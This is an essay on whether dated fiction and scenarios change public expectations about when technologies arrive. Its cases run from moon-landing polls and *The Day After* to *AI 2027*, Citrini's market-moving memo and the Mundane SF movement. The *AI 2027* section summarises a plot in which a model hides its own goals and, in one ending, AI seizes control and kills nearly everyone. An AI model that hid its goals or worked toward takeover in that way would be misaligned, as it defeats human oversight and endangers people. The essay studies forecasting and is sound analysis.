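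Expectations seem to have moved even further between the second poll and the third. In the mid-1950s 38% expected a landing within 50 years, and in 1957 about the same share expected one within roughly 25. But respondents to the earlier polls answered yes or no about a given deadline, while those in 1957 guessed a date, which rather assumes that a landing will happen. As in the surveys of AI researchers, this change of format could explain part of the apparent movement. Sputnik may also have contributed, but Edwards-Levy gives only the year of the poll, so it is unclear whether the poll came before or after the launch.

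By December 1959, real spacecraft had made fiction a much less important source of expectations. A Soviet probe had hit the Moon that September, and another had photographed its far side in October. These missions probably explain why more Americans expected the Soviet Union to land people there first, although that question was about who would arrive, not when.

A 1969 poll also suggests that familiarity with a fictional technology does not necessarily lead people to expect it soon. Gallup asked Americans what they expected the world to look like in 1990. Only 18% expected people to be living on the Moon, although the first landing took place in the year of the poll and *2001: A Space Odyssey* had shown a lunar base in detail a year earlier. 70% expected a cure for cancer, a much less prominent subject in popular fiction.

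Wiseman and Watt (2022), in *Experiencing the impossible and creativity*, repeat another author's claim that science fiction books, comics and radio shows played a key role in persuading the public and policymakers to support the lunar programme. This claim concerns support for the programme rather than beliefs about its timing, and polls cast doubt on it as far as the public is concerned. In a 1970 Harris poll cited by Edwards-Levy, just 39% of Americans thought the landing had been worth its cost.

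Fiction may therefore have played a modest part in leading Americans to expect space travel sooner in the years before Sputnik, as part of a publicity campaign that engineers largely led. The polls cannot separate the effect of the fiction from that of the engineers.

### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. It was set in the present, so the danger it showed was immediate. Researchers knew about the broadcast weeks in advance and carried out scores of studies of its effects.

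Before the film, estimates of how many people expected a nuclear war varied widely between surveys. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film's reception, cites a poll from late 1981 in which three quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. People in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of one in their lifetimes at a third on average, while people in Chicago put it at a half (Fiske, 1986, *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*). Differences this large would hide any plausible effect of a film, so only studies that asked the same question before and after the broadcast are of much use.

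Fiske reviewed those studies and concluded that the film had "essentially no impact" on how likely people thought nuclear war was. It also had no measurable effect on their views of arms control or defence spending. Viewers did become considerably more pessimistic about food, medical care, shelter and their own chances of survival in the aftermath. They also thought about nuclear war more often, but that effect faded after several weeks.

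This result is surprising if imagining an event makes it seem more likely, as it did for Carroll's students in 1976. Viewers may already have imagined nuclear war many times. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, a master's thesis on the media events of that autumn, cites a March 1982 poll in which 53% of respondents said they would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war. The film's content may also have mattered. Overpeck describes how its makers focused on ordinary families instead of war rooms and dropped a reference to new American missiles in Europe. Viewers therefore saw the consequences of a war in detail but learned less about how one might start, which could matter because Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters gave higher estimates when they read about a cause.

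Contrary to findings that estimates stayed the same, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) report in *Fallout From The Day After* that the film and the controversy around it had a substantial impact on estimates of the probability of nuclear war. Their summary does not say whether the estimates rose or fell. They surveyed the same households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and many of the changes they found occurred in the whole sample, not only among people who had watched.

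Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, carried out national telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening it was broadcast. They found that the film did not transform views of nuclear war or armaments. The one surprising change, which they describe as a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, was in President Reagan's favour.

The timing of the first survey may explain the disagreement. By the evening of the broadcast, people had heard about the film for weeks, so any effect of the publicity was already part of Crossen and colleagues' starting point. Schofield and Pavelchak's earlier baseline could capture more of it. But a longer interval also lets in more news. Two days after the broadcast the West German parliament approved the deployment of American missiles, and the next day the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva. Viewers and non-viewers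 heard about both, so a change in the whole sample could come from the publicity, the missiles or the talks. (The NATO exercise Able Archer, which the Soviet military nearly mistook for preparations for an attack that same month, is not a candidate, because the public did not know about it.)

Overpeck cites a poll, reported in *Time* magazine, in which more people thought nuclear war was unlikely after watching the film than before, and more supported Reagan's nuclear policies. Many people had feared the opposite effect. Straight after the film, Secretary of State George Shultz told viewers in an ABC interview that the government had nuclear weapons only to make sure that nobody used them. People who kept watching may have been responding to him.

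National polls for *Time* show most clearly when worry about nuclear war rose, because pollsters asked the same question several times. Powell reports that 51% of Americans worried "a lot" about the possibility of nuclear war in June 1983, 59% in late September and 60% in early December. Nearly all of the rise came before the film. A more likely cause is that a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing everyone on board. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to four points, so the one-point increase between the last two polls is not evidence that worry rose.

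Powell also averaged the polls on how likely nuclear war was. About 40% of respondents called it likely or inevitable in 1982 and about 39% in 1983. These averages are rough and are weak evidence of when people expected a war, because they combine answers to questions about "the next few years", the next five to ten years and whether war was inevitable at all.

Most of these surveys could have missed a small effect. Suppose half of all adults watched *The Day After* and the share of viewers who considered nuclear war likely rose by six points. The national figure would rise by only three points, which is within the usual margin of error. But the film had a very large audience, a frightening subject and a present-day setting, yet there is no consistent sign that it made people think nuclear war more likely. This is the best evidence from any of the three episodes, and it counts against a large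 effect.

### Fiction that inspires the people who build the technology

Fiction might also bring a technology nearer by inspiring people to build it. The usual example is H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which introduced the term "atomic bomb" and set the discovery that made such weapons possible in 1933. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932. He conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. The novelist Max Harms, in an essay on the influence of fiction, suggests that Szilard thought of the book at that moment and that it drove him to prove Rutherford wrong.

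Szilard's own account is more modest. Harms quotes him as saying that the book made a great impression but that he regarded it only as fiction. In the full passage, from recollections published after his death, Szilard adds that it did not start him thinking about whether such things could really happen. So by his account, a vivid novel with a date in it did not change his belief about when the technology would arrive. He did credit Wells's novel with teaching him what a chain reaction could lead to, which is why he wanted secrecy when he applied for a patent on it in 1934.

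Wells based the novel on *The Interpretation of Radium*, a popular book by the chemist Frederick Soddy, and Szilard could have reached the same ideas without reading Wells. After German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, several research groups saw within months that a chain reaction might be possible. If Szilard had never read Wells, the first reactor might still have started up in 1942, or a little later.

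In *The Future Is Now* (2010), David Kirby, who studies science in cinema, gives a more general account of how films promote technologies. He uses the term "diegetic prototype" for a device that exists only in a film, where it works perfectly and the characters treat it as an everyday object. Such a device can convince audiences that a technology is needed, practical and safe. Scientists who advise filmmakers may want this effect because it can help them raise money for a real prototype. John Underkoffler, for example, designed the gesture-controlled computer in *Minority Report* (2002) and later founded a company to build such systems.

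Kirby's evidence is mainly about how filmmakers and their advisers work and what they hoped to achieve. Judging whether a film made a technology arrive sooner would also require knowing when it would have arrived without the film. Sometimes the real device is already well advanced when the film is made. Robert Jarvik advised the makers of *Threshold* (1981), a film about the first permanent artificial heart, and surgeons implanted one of his hearts in a patient in December 1982. A viewer who expected artificial hearts soon after seeing the film would have been right, mostly because its adviser was already building one.

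Fiction can bring forward the date a technology arrives, which makes it harder to judge whether the fiction misleads its readers. Suppose a technology would arrive in 2050 if nobody wrote about it, but a popular novel attracts enough engineers and money to bring it forward to 2047. A reader who changes her estimate from 2050 to 2047 has become more accurate, even if she only anchored on a date in the book. If she changes it to 2040, she has moved in the right direction but overshot by seven years.

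A randomized experiment can still measure how the novel affects beliefs, because the technology will arrive on the same day for readers and the control group. The novel's effect on engineers gives everyone a reason to expect the technology sooner, including people who have not read it but know that many engineers have.

Fiction about a disaster can also make that disaster less likely. Reagan wrote that *The Day After* left him "greatly depressed" and determined to prevent a nuclear war. Overpeck sees no immediate change in his foreign policy, but Powell believes the film contributed to a change of heart that led to his later negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev on eliminating medium-range nuclear missiles. If Powell is right, the film made nuclear war a little less likely, and the viewers who told pollsters so in 1983 were correct, though they could not have known about its effect on Reagan.

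## AI 2027 and other AI scenarios with dates

On 3 April 2025, a small group of forecasters published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month account of how AI could overtake its makers within three years. *AI 2027* called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task, could arrive by the end of the decade. The scenario attracted more attention than its authors expected, and its title contains a date, so it is an obvious place to look for readers who changed their timeline beliefs because of a story. Press coverage, online comments and the authors' own records show how people read it, but they are a poor substitute for polls like those researchers carried out before and after *The Day After*.

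### The plot and its two endings

*AI 2027* is the sequel to a shorter scenario about the years up to 2026, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2021. He founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He worked on it full time with Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, while Romeo Dean helped part time. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and the foreword credits him with "the fun parts of the story". The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

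*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, an invented American company. In mid-2025 AI agents are unreliable even at simple tasks. By early 2026 OpenBrain is using AI to improve its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could alone, and late that year 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. In 2027 China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and AI takes over first the company's coding and then its research, with each generation helping to build the next. A model called Agent-4 develops goals of its own and hides them, and in October a whistleblower leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to keep racing against China or slow down.

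In one ending of *AI 2027*, the race continues, superintelligence arrives by December 2027, and robots build a vast new economy over the next two years. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI and humans stay in control. Eli Lifland and his coauthors thought the first ending more likely. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk, Lifland said they wrote the second partly to show what success would require. They also worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

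Lifland said he and his co-authors wrote AI 2027 as a story because a story feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. They tried to get the broad outline right and knowingly filled it with unlikely details. He recalled putting the probability that AI would develop the particular goals it has in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. A reader who finds the story more probable because of such details commits the conjunction fallacy, even if the broad forecast turns out to be right.

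### Why the year was 2027

According to Lifland, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median date when they started writing AI 2027 in early 2024. Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, which require it to plan, notice its mistakes and correct them. Companies had done little training on such tasks, and he thought scaling it up might be enough. He also knew of no benchmark that seemed likely to remain unsolved after 2027.

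The team later based much of its forecast on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long tasks take people, and defines an AI's time horizon as the length of task at which the AI succeeds half the time. Lifland extrapolated the growth of this time horizon and estimated how long the horizon would have to be before AI could do all of a company's coding. In the original model he gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which each doubling takes equally long, and 45% to faster growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. He gave the remaining 10% to slower growth.

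The faster kind of growth can produce very early dates. In a simplified version, the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fixed fraction r of the time before it. Even infinitely many doublings then take only

d + dr + dr² + … = d / (1 − r) months.

If the first doubling takes six months and each later one is 10% shorter, the time horizon becomes infinite after 60 months. If each is 20% shorter, it becomes infinite after 30 months, two and a half years sooner. Lifland said he chose the percentage partly by intuition and partly by checking the fit with past data. His intuition was that going from a 100-year task to a 500-year one is easier than going from a one-minute task to a five-minute one, because an AI that can do a 100-year task already has most of the skills long tasks require.

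Two versions of the model gave median arrival dates of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that could take over the coding at a leading AI company. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for the model being wrong. FutureSearch, the forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast published with the story, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected.

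Kokotajlo's median had also moved before publication. The table shows his and Lifland's median dates for AGI, here meaning AI that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The figures come from AI Futures Project's January 2026 post, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| When they gave the estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when work on the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
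| April 2025, when the scenario came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

At publication, the title year was one year earlier than Kokotajlo's median and four years earlier than Lifland's. Lifland said the whole team still regarded 2027 as one of the most likely single years, or close to it. The most likely year, or mode, can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and a smaller chance in each later year. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%.

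Moving the story's events to 2028 or 2029 would also have taken a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes to the timing even as its forecasts developed.

The table also hints at how writing such a story affects its writers. Between January 2024 and April 2025, both men spent months imagining an AI takeover in detail. Over that period, Kokotajlo's date moved a year later and Lifland's moved seven years earlier, which reduced the gap between them from eleven years to three. If imagining a takeover had simply made it seem closer, both dates should have moved earlier. Lifland attributes his change to early results from the model, better test scores than he had expected and, in part, time spent around people with earlier dates. Two cases prove very little, but these changes look more like the result of colleagues influencing each other than of writing the story.

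### A forecast, science fiction or a prophecy

Some readers treated AI 2027 as a serious forecast. Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in May 2025, in an interview that touched on the AI race with China. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. We can't infer from either event when the politicians expected advanced AI. A senator might invite Kokotajlo because she thinks his date is right, or because she thinks even a small chance that it is right justifies a hearing.

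Other readers called it science fiction. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, dismissed some of its conclusions as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". One of the scenario's authors had earlier written that Marcus read a draft and liked it, and he could have liked it while rejecting those conclusions.

Chinese readers were similarly divided. Within a day of publication, the technology outlet Xinzhiyuan ran an article announcing that a doomsday timeline had arrived, with superintelligence taking over the world in 2027. The article reduced the story to a list of dates and left out everything about China. In a discussion with over 155,000 views on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, some contributors dismissed the scenario as semi-science fiction, while another took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up. The blogger Liu Wei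 compared the scenario's dates with the later dates given by Metaculus and surveys of AI researchers. Readers of his post saw several dates, so they should have been less prone to anchoring on 2027 than readers of Xinzhiyuan's list.

The third reading, that the authors had claimed certainty, spread in the press when they revised their dates. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), an article in the business magazine *Inc.*, began by saying that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, the deaths come in 2030, and only in one of the two endings.

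The AI Futures Project wrote its January 2026 post to correct an article in *Inc.* and others in the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mirror*. The group objected that it had never been confident about 2027. It also complained that several newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing the mode of its old forecast with the median of a new one, and had mistaken a forecast made with Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's. The *Inc.* article gave 2034 as Kokotajlo's new date for superintelligence, which makes it look as if he had added seven years, but his median for AGI had moved by about two and a half.

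AI 2027 made some of these mistakes easy to make. Its foreword described the scenario as the team's "best guess". A passage about AI's progress during 2027 used the phrase "roughly our median guess", which readers could easily take to refer to the year, although the rest of the sentence is about the speed of progress. It was November 2025, more than seven months after publication, before the team added a note explaining that 2027 was their mode and that their medians were later. Lifland acknowledged that the title had led many people to focus on the date more than the team had anticipated.

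These errors could have led some readers to expect AI later. Someone who saw only a headline about an expert postponing the predicted end of humanity might have concluded that predictions of AI arriving soon had been discredited. The scenario itself could have led its readers to expect AI sooner.

Some critics objected to the form as well as the date. The blogger titotal criticised the timelines model and questioned the value of such forecasting exercises. Lifland accepted some of the technical points and changed the model, but rejected essentially all of the broader argument. In an online discussion, a climate researcher complained that disaster scenarios in climate science get much more outside review, and suggested publishing experts' comments alongside the story. One AI 2027 author liked the suggestion but doubted that favourable comments from sceptics would reassure distressed readers,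 because such comments would make the scenario harder to dismiss.

### The authors' dates since publication

The team kept revising its forecasts. The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), released in December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

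AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

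Their main reason was a METR study of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), which carries another article by Xinzhiyuan, describes it in some detail. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined test score, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. AI's contribution alone would then make progress

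1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues also arrived at 1.7, which they calculated was five months ahead of the scenario. Their own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed by November 2026.

A superhuman AI researcher is an earlier milestone than the AGI in the table. By November, Lifland and colleagues gave chances ranging from 35% to 65% that AGI would arrive before 2028. Those who gave more than 50% had a median of 2027 or earlier, which is sooner than Kokotajlo's median when *AI 2027* came out. The press had reported in January that he was backing away from his date.

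### Why one text cannot take the credit

Lifland believes that many readers of *AI 2027* came to think that advanced AI could arrive quickly. He may well be right, but to test this, researchers would need to know when the same readers expected advanced AI to arrive, both before and after they read the scenario. Even then, researchers would struggle to separate the scenario's influence from that of other events in the spring of 2025.

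Expectations were already changing when *AI 2027* appeared. In early 2025, after OpenAI introduced its reasoning models o1 and o3, a belief in short timelines "swept the AI world", according to Wiblin (2026). METR published its time-horizon measure in March, two weeks before the scenario, and OpenAI released the full version of o3 two weeks after it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic had named nearly the same date as the scenario, expecting "powerful AI" by early 2027, although Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that only about a 6% chance. Someone who began predicting AGI in 2027 that spring could therefore have got the year from Anthropic rather than from the scenario.

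Some of the evidence behind *AI 2027* also influenced its readers. Lifland used METR's measure to forecast when AI would automate coding, and other forecasters could use it to revise their own dates. Their forecasts would then agree with his even if they had never read *AI 2027*. The same problem arises with Chesney's invasion story, because the Franco-Prussian War could have influenced both the story and its readers.

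Forecasting sites such as Metaculus record users' predictions over time, but these records may not show why the predictions changed. Suppose a site's median date for AGI moved two years earlier between March and May 2025. Monthly figures could not show whether the cause was METR, *AI 2027* or o3. Daily figures would be better, because a sudden jump on 4 April could not be due to o3, which came out on 16 April. But many forecasters update their predictions only occasionally, so someone persuaded by the scenario on 4 April might not enter a new date until May.

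A much larger rise in answers of 2027 than in answers of 2026 or 2028 would be stronger evidence that readers had anchored on the title. Impressive new models should make people expect AGI earlier in general, which would raise the number of answers for every year from 2026 to 2029. Anthropic's prediction could also produce a peak at 2027, so researchers would also have to ask people whether they had heard of the scenario.

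Surveys of people who watched a video about *AI 2027* would have the same problem as surveys of science fiction fans, since viewers may have clicked on it because they already expected AGI soon.

Wiblin recalls that in the second half of 2025, expectations swung back to even later dates than before the reasoning models came out. *AI 2027* was still online and famous, but within months other influences had outweighed any push it had given people who follow AI closely toward earlier dates.

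*AI 2027* may have done little to make the wider American public expect advanced AI sooner. In the Sentience Institute's late 2024 survey, respondents already typically expected human-like AI, general intelligence and superintelligence in two to five years, or roughly 2026 to 2029. The scenario could have had more influence on people who thought such AI would never come, but a median that leaves them out would not show that effect.

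The revisions of November 2026 are easier to explain because people gave their reasons. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that many people reconsidered their timelines in response to METR's study of Anthropic. *AI 2027* served as a yardstick, as its authors said the new evidence put the world five months ahead of the story. The story may have made METR's figures easier to grasp, but a researcher surveying people that month could have mistaken the effect of the figures for an effect of the story.

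### Citrini's scenario and the stock market

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment newsletter Citrini Research published another dated scenario, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. It reached investors, whose reactions show up in share prices within hours. The scenario is written as a memo from June 2028, looking back on a financial crisis that began when AI replaced large numbers of office workers. Its preface describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction".

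The next day the Dow Jones index fell more than 800 points, a little under 2%. Shares in DoorDash, American Express, KKR and Blackstone each lost at least 6%, according to The Edge Singapore, and several other companies Citrini had mentioned, including Visa and Mastercard, lost at least 4%. IBM fell 13%, its worst day since 2000. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) adds that the software companies Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9%.

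Journalists disagreed about how much of this to blame on Citrini. TheStreet Pro called the memo the main reason for the selling, and The Independent's *Doomsday AI report goes viral* (2026) also blamed it for falling share prices. Small thought uncertainty about trade policy had contributed. The Edge Singapore mentions a warning from the writer and former trader Nassim Taleb that software companies could go bankrupt. IBM had a separate problem, because Anthropic announced that Monday that its coding tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many companies still use on IBM mainframes.

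Investors had also been worrying about AI for weeks. Earlier that month, the AI executive Matt Shumer had published an essay urging office workers to be afraid, and it had 85 million views on X by the end of the month, according to Fortune (2026). Some investors may already have been close to selling, and Citrini's memo may have affected only which day they sold.

Financial economists deal with such questions by estimating how far a share would have fallen anyway. Suppose that American Express usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. If the market fell 1.7% that Monday, American Express should have lost about 2%. It lost at least 6%, so general bad news, such as uncertainty about trade, leaves at least four points of the drop unexplained.

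Citrini's memo did not necessarily cause those four points. Citrini had picked companies that seemed vulnerable to AI, so other news about AI would hurt them too. A fairer test would compare them with equally vulnerable companies that the memo did not mention. If the companies in the memo fell much further, the memo was probably the cause. The test should also include every company in the memo, because news reports tend to list the biggest losers.

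In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman saw a parallel with Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which imitated news bulletins about a Martian invasion. Krugman repeats the familiar account that thousands of listeners panicked, although some media historians think newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic. A listener who fled her home must have believed in the Martians, but a trader who believed none of Citrini's memo could still sell shares in American Express because she expected other people to sell.

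Some professionals rejected the scenario outright. Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal criticizing it for ignoring basic economics, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Monday's selling therefore does not show what investors in general had come to believe.

Even if every seller had been sincere, the fall in prices would not show that anyone had changed their mind about when AI would arrive. Suppose investors discount future profits at 8% a year and are certain that AI will permanently halve a company's otherwise steady profits in ten years. If they bring that date forward to about seven and a half years from now, the shares lose roughly 6% of their value. The shares also lose roughly 6% if investors keep the date at ten years but raise the probability that AI will halve profits from 50% to 73%. To distinguish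 a change in date from a change in probability, someone would have had to ask investors on Friday, and again on Monday, whether they expected AI to replace office workers and, if so, when.

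## The dispute within science fiction over realism and imagination

Gary Marcus called some of the conclusions in *AI 2027* science fiction, meaning that nobody should believe them. Science fiction writers themselves disagree about how much readers should believe the futures they describe. Some try to show what could happen, while others use an invented future to describe the present or to inspire engineers. A date in a novel may therefore be the writer's estimate of when a technology will arrive, a goal for engineers, or just part of the setting.

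### Verne, Wells and Heinlein

In Jules Verne's *From the Earth to the Moon* (1865), a gun club builds an enormous cannon to shoot three travellers into space. The travellers in H. G. Wells's *The First Men in the Moon* (1901) use a sphere coated with cavorite, an imaginary substance that blocks gravity. Verne objected in a 1903 interview. "I make use of physics," he said. "He invents." He challenged Wells to produce the substance. Wells accepted the distinction in a 1933 preface, writing that his early romances did not pretend to deal with possible things.

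Verne's physics would have killed his travellers. His cannon was 900 feet (274 metres) long, and the shell had to leave it at about 11,000 metres per second. Even if the shell accelerated evenly along the whole barrel, its acceleration would be

v² / 2L = 11,000² / (2 × 274) ≈ 220,000 metres per second squared,

or more than 22,000 times that of gravity. Verne could fairly say that cannons and gunpowder existed. That did not make the trip possible, let alone likely in the years after the American Civil War, when he set it.

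Robert Heinlein, who co-wrote *Destination Moon*, made a broader case for realism in a 1957 lecture at the University of Chicago. He defined nearly all science fiction as "realistic speculation about possible future events", grounded in knowledge of the real world and of scientific method. But in an essay ten years earlier, he had allowed writers to replace an accepted theory as long as the new one explained the known facts equally well.

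An event can be possible by 2030 even if it has only a one in a thousand chance of happening by then. So if a writer follows Heinlein's rule, readers can infer that she knew of no fact that contradicted her story, but they learn almost nothing about how likely she thought its date was.

### The Mundane Manifesto

In 2004, the novelist Geoff Ryman and his students at Clarion West, a writing workshop in Seattle, wrote a stricter programme called the Mundane Manifesto. Mundane science fiction keeps to Earth and the nearby solar system, and to technology that is believable given current science.

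In the Manifesto, Ryman and his students wrote that interstellar travel is unlikely, as is a universe full of worlds as hospitable as Earth. They saw no evidence of intelligent life elsewhere and thought that aliens, if they exist, would probably find the distances as hard to cross as we do. They also considered it highly unlikely that there are other universes to visit, and concluded that humanity's most likely future is on Earth and in this solar system.

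They therefore promised to write stories without interstellar travel, parallel worlds, magic, time travel or teleportation. Aliens could appear only if contact was distant, difficult and expensive. They still allowed robotics, virtual realities, enhanced genomes, nanotechnology and quantum mechanics as themes, and invited others to extend the list. The tone was partly joking. They called the banned ideas "Stupidities", looked forward to burning them, and promised to burn the Manifesto too as soon as it became boring.

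The Manifesto describes faster-than-light travel as wish fulfilment rather than serious speculation. In Locus' interview *Geoff Ryman* (2006), Ryman said the movement began when the British writer Julian Todd complained that nobody was writing about oil or ecology, and that stories about flying to the stars implied that people could use up this planet and move to another. But Ryman said he was gradually won over by the argument that writers should favour the more likely over the least likely, especially when the least likely "happens to coincide with all your hopes, dreams, and desires".

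This is sensible advice for forecasters as well as novelists, since people who want something to happen may overestimate its chances. But it guards only against wishful thinking. A writer may also choose an AI that kills everyone because it makes a good plot, although hardly anyone wishes for it. Wishing for an event also doesn't make it unlikely, as people dreamed of reaching the Moon for centuries before they did.

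Ryman also said, in a December 2007 interview with the science fiction site io9, that the better novels have no perceptible effect on society, whereas films and television relentlessly show people that it will be easy to fly to green, habitable worlds. He gave no evidence for this. The weak link between viewing and belief in terraforming, described earlier, offers him little support, because his claim was about easily reaching planets that are already habitable, and terraforming is a hard way to make a planet habitable.

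Finally, the Manifesto promised writers that focusing on what science makes likely would be a relief, because it would give them "a sense of being honest". The critic Abigail Nussbaum, in *It's Almost Obligatory* (2005), asked what honesty has to do with fiction, and objected to applying the word to "what is ultimately groundless speculation". She thought the movement gave science a moral value and treated fiction as harmless fun at best.

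Her objection is relevant to the dates novelists choose. Whether a novelist includes an artificial mind in 2030 or leaves it out, the choice is neither a lie nor a truthful claim. Honesty would matter only if the novelist offered 2030 as an estimate.

Nussbaum then looked through her recent reading and found, to her surprise, that most of her favourite science fiction was Mundane. She counted David Brin's *Kiln People*, in which people copy their minds into short-lived clay bodies, as Mundane. The first commenter on her post was incredulous that she had called it plausible.

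### Conscious machines under a rule of plausibility

Applying a rule of plausibility requires judging what can arrive and, for a story with a date, by when. The Mundane writers' judgement of computers became harsher between 2004 and 2007, as they prepared a special issue of the British magazine *Interzone*. In April, *Interzone Goes Mundane* (Adams, 2007) reproduced Ryman's call for stories. In September, *Mundane science fiction* (Sanford, 2007) described a checklist on the submission form. The table compares the call and the checklist with the Manifesto.

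| | Manifesto, 2004 | Call for stories, April 2007 | Checklist, September 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster-than-light travel | barred | barred | barred |
| Human immortality | not listed | barred | barred |
| Nanotechnology | open as a theme | not listed | nanobots barred |
| Conscious computers | not listed, but robotics open | not listed | barred |
| Downloading a brain | not listed | not listed | barred |

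Scientists had not ruled out conscious computers in those three years. Not everyone applied the same limits, either. Ryman told io9 that Charles Stross regarded his own novel *Glasshouse* as Mundane, although its characters routinely copy and edit their minds.

People who thought the barred inventions would come one day could still answer the call for stories if they set their story before the first of these inventions became possible "within your own personal belief system", as Adams quotes Ryman. The dates open to a writer therefore depend on when she expects the inventions to arrive. Under the checklist, a writer who expects conscious computers in 2035 has to set her story before then, while one who expects none of the inventions ever can choose any year. A story with a near date and no AI in it could thus come from a writer who expects AI soon.

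If cultivation theory is right, someone who read only Mundane stories for years might come to see a future without thinking machines as normal, and so expect human-level AI to arrive later or never, but nobody has tested this.

Members of the movement also had artistic reasons for excluding AI. In *The Panasonic Professor*, goatchurch (2007), a contributor to the Mundane SF blog, discussed a talk by the roboticist Rodney Brooks at that year's Singularity Summit. (The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast or strange to foresee.) Brooks said that Hollywood adds one thing to the world exactly as it is, whereas the world would change a great deal before any artificial general intelligence appeared. Goatchurch preferred "if" it appeared to Brooks's "when", but agreed with him about the changes that would come first. Goatchurch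 complained that stories about thinking computers skip these changes and are almost always unoriginal, and concluded that the trope "has got to go".

The blog's reviewers applied the same taste. In *Mundanespotting December 2007* (Mundane SF, 2008), one of them sorted a month's magazine stories and set aside one about a weather satellite that becomes intelligent as an asteroid approaches, calling it "too cyberfantastic" to bother with.

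The complaint about skipped stages has held up better than the ban. A few months after the release of ChatGPT, the computer scientist Donald Knuth remarked that, as far as he knew, no novelist had realised that a singularity would almost surely follow a period in which machines were, say, 0.01% intelligent and millions of people could talk to them at practically no cost (quoted in Willison, 2023). A Mundane story of 2007 could have described that period and would have looked prophetic. Its author would have had to leave out machine consciousness, but this would have been easy because a computer can be very capable without having any experiences.

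A novelist who did fill in the intermediate stages might also change readers' expectations more, since a plausible cause can make an outcome easier to believe, as it did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. So the Mundane methods Ryman intended as a discipline for writers could make a wrong date more persuasive than a wild story would.

### Rucker's objections and Todd's reply

In July 2007 the mathematician and novelist Rudy Rucker wrote in *On Mundane SF* that he had "so many objections" to the movement. He did not think science fiction had to predict possible futures. He compared it to surrealism, because it shocks people into noticing how odd the world already is. He considered futurism a different business, which he said could be rudely described as telling businessmen inspiring things that will supposedly make them money. He tried to keep the science in his own novels self-consistent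 but did not care whether it was realistic.

On this view, an author chooses the year in a story for artistic effect. A reader who anchors on the date in one of Rucker's novels is therefore relying on a number that Rucker did not intend as a forecast.

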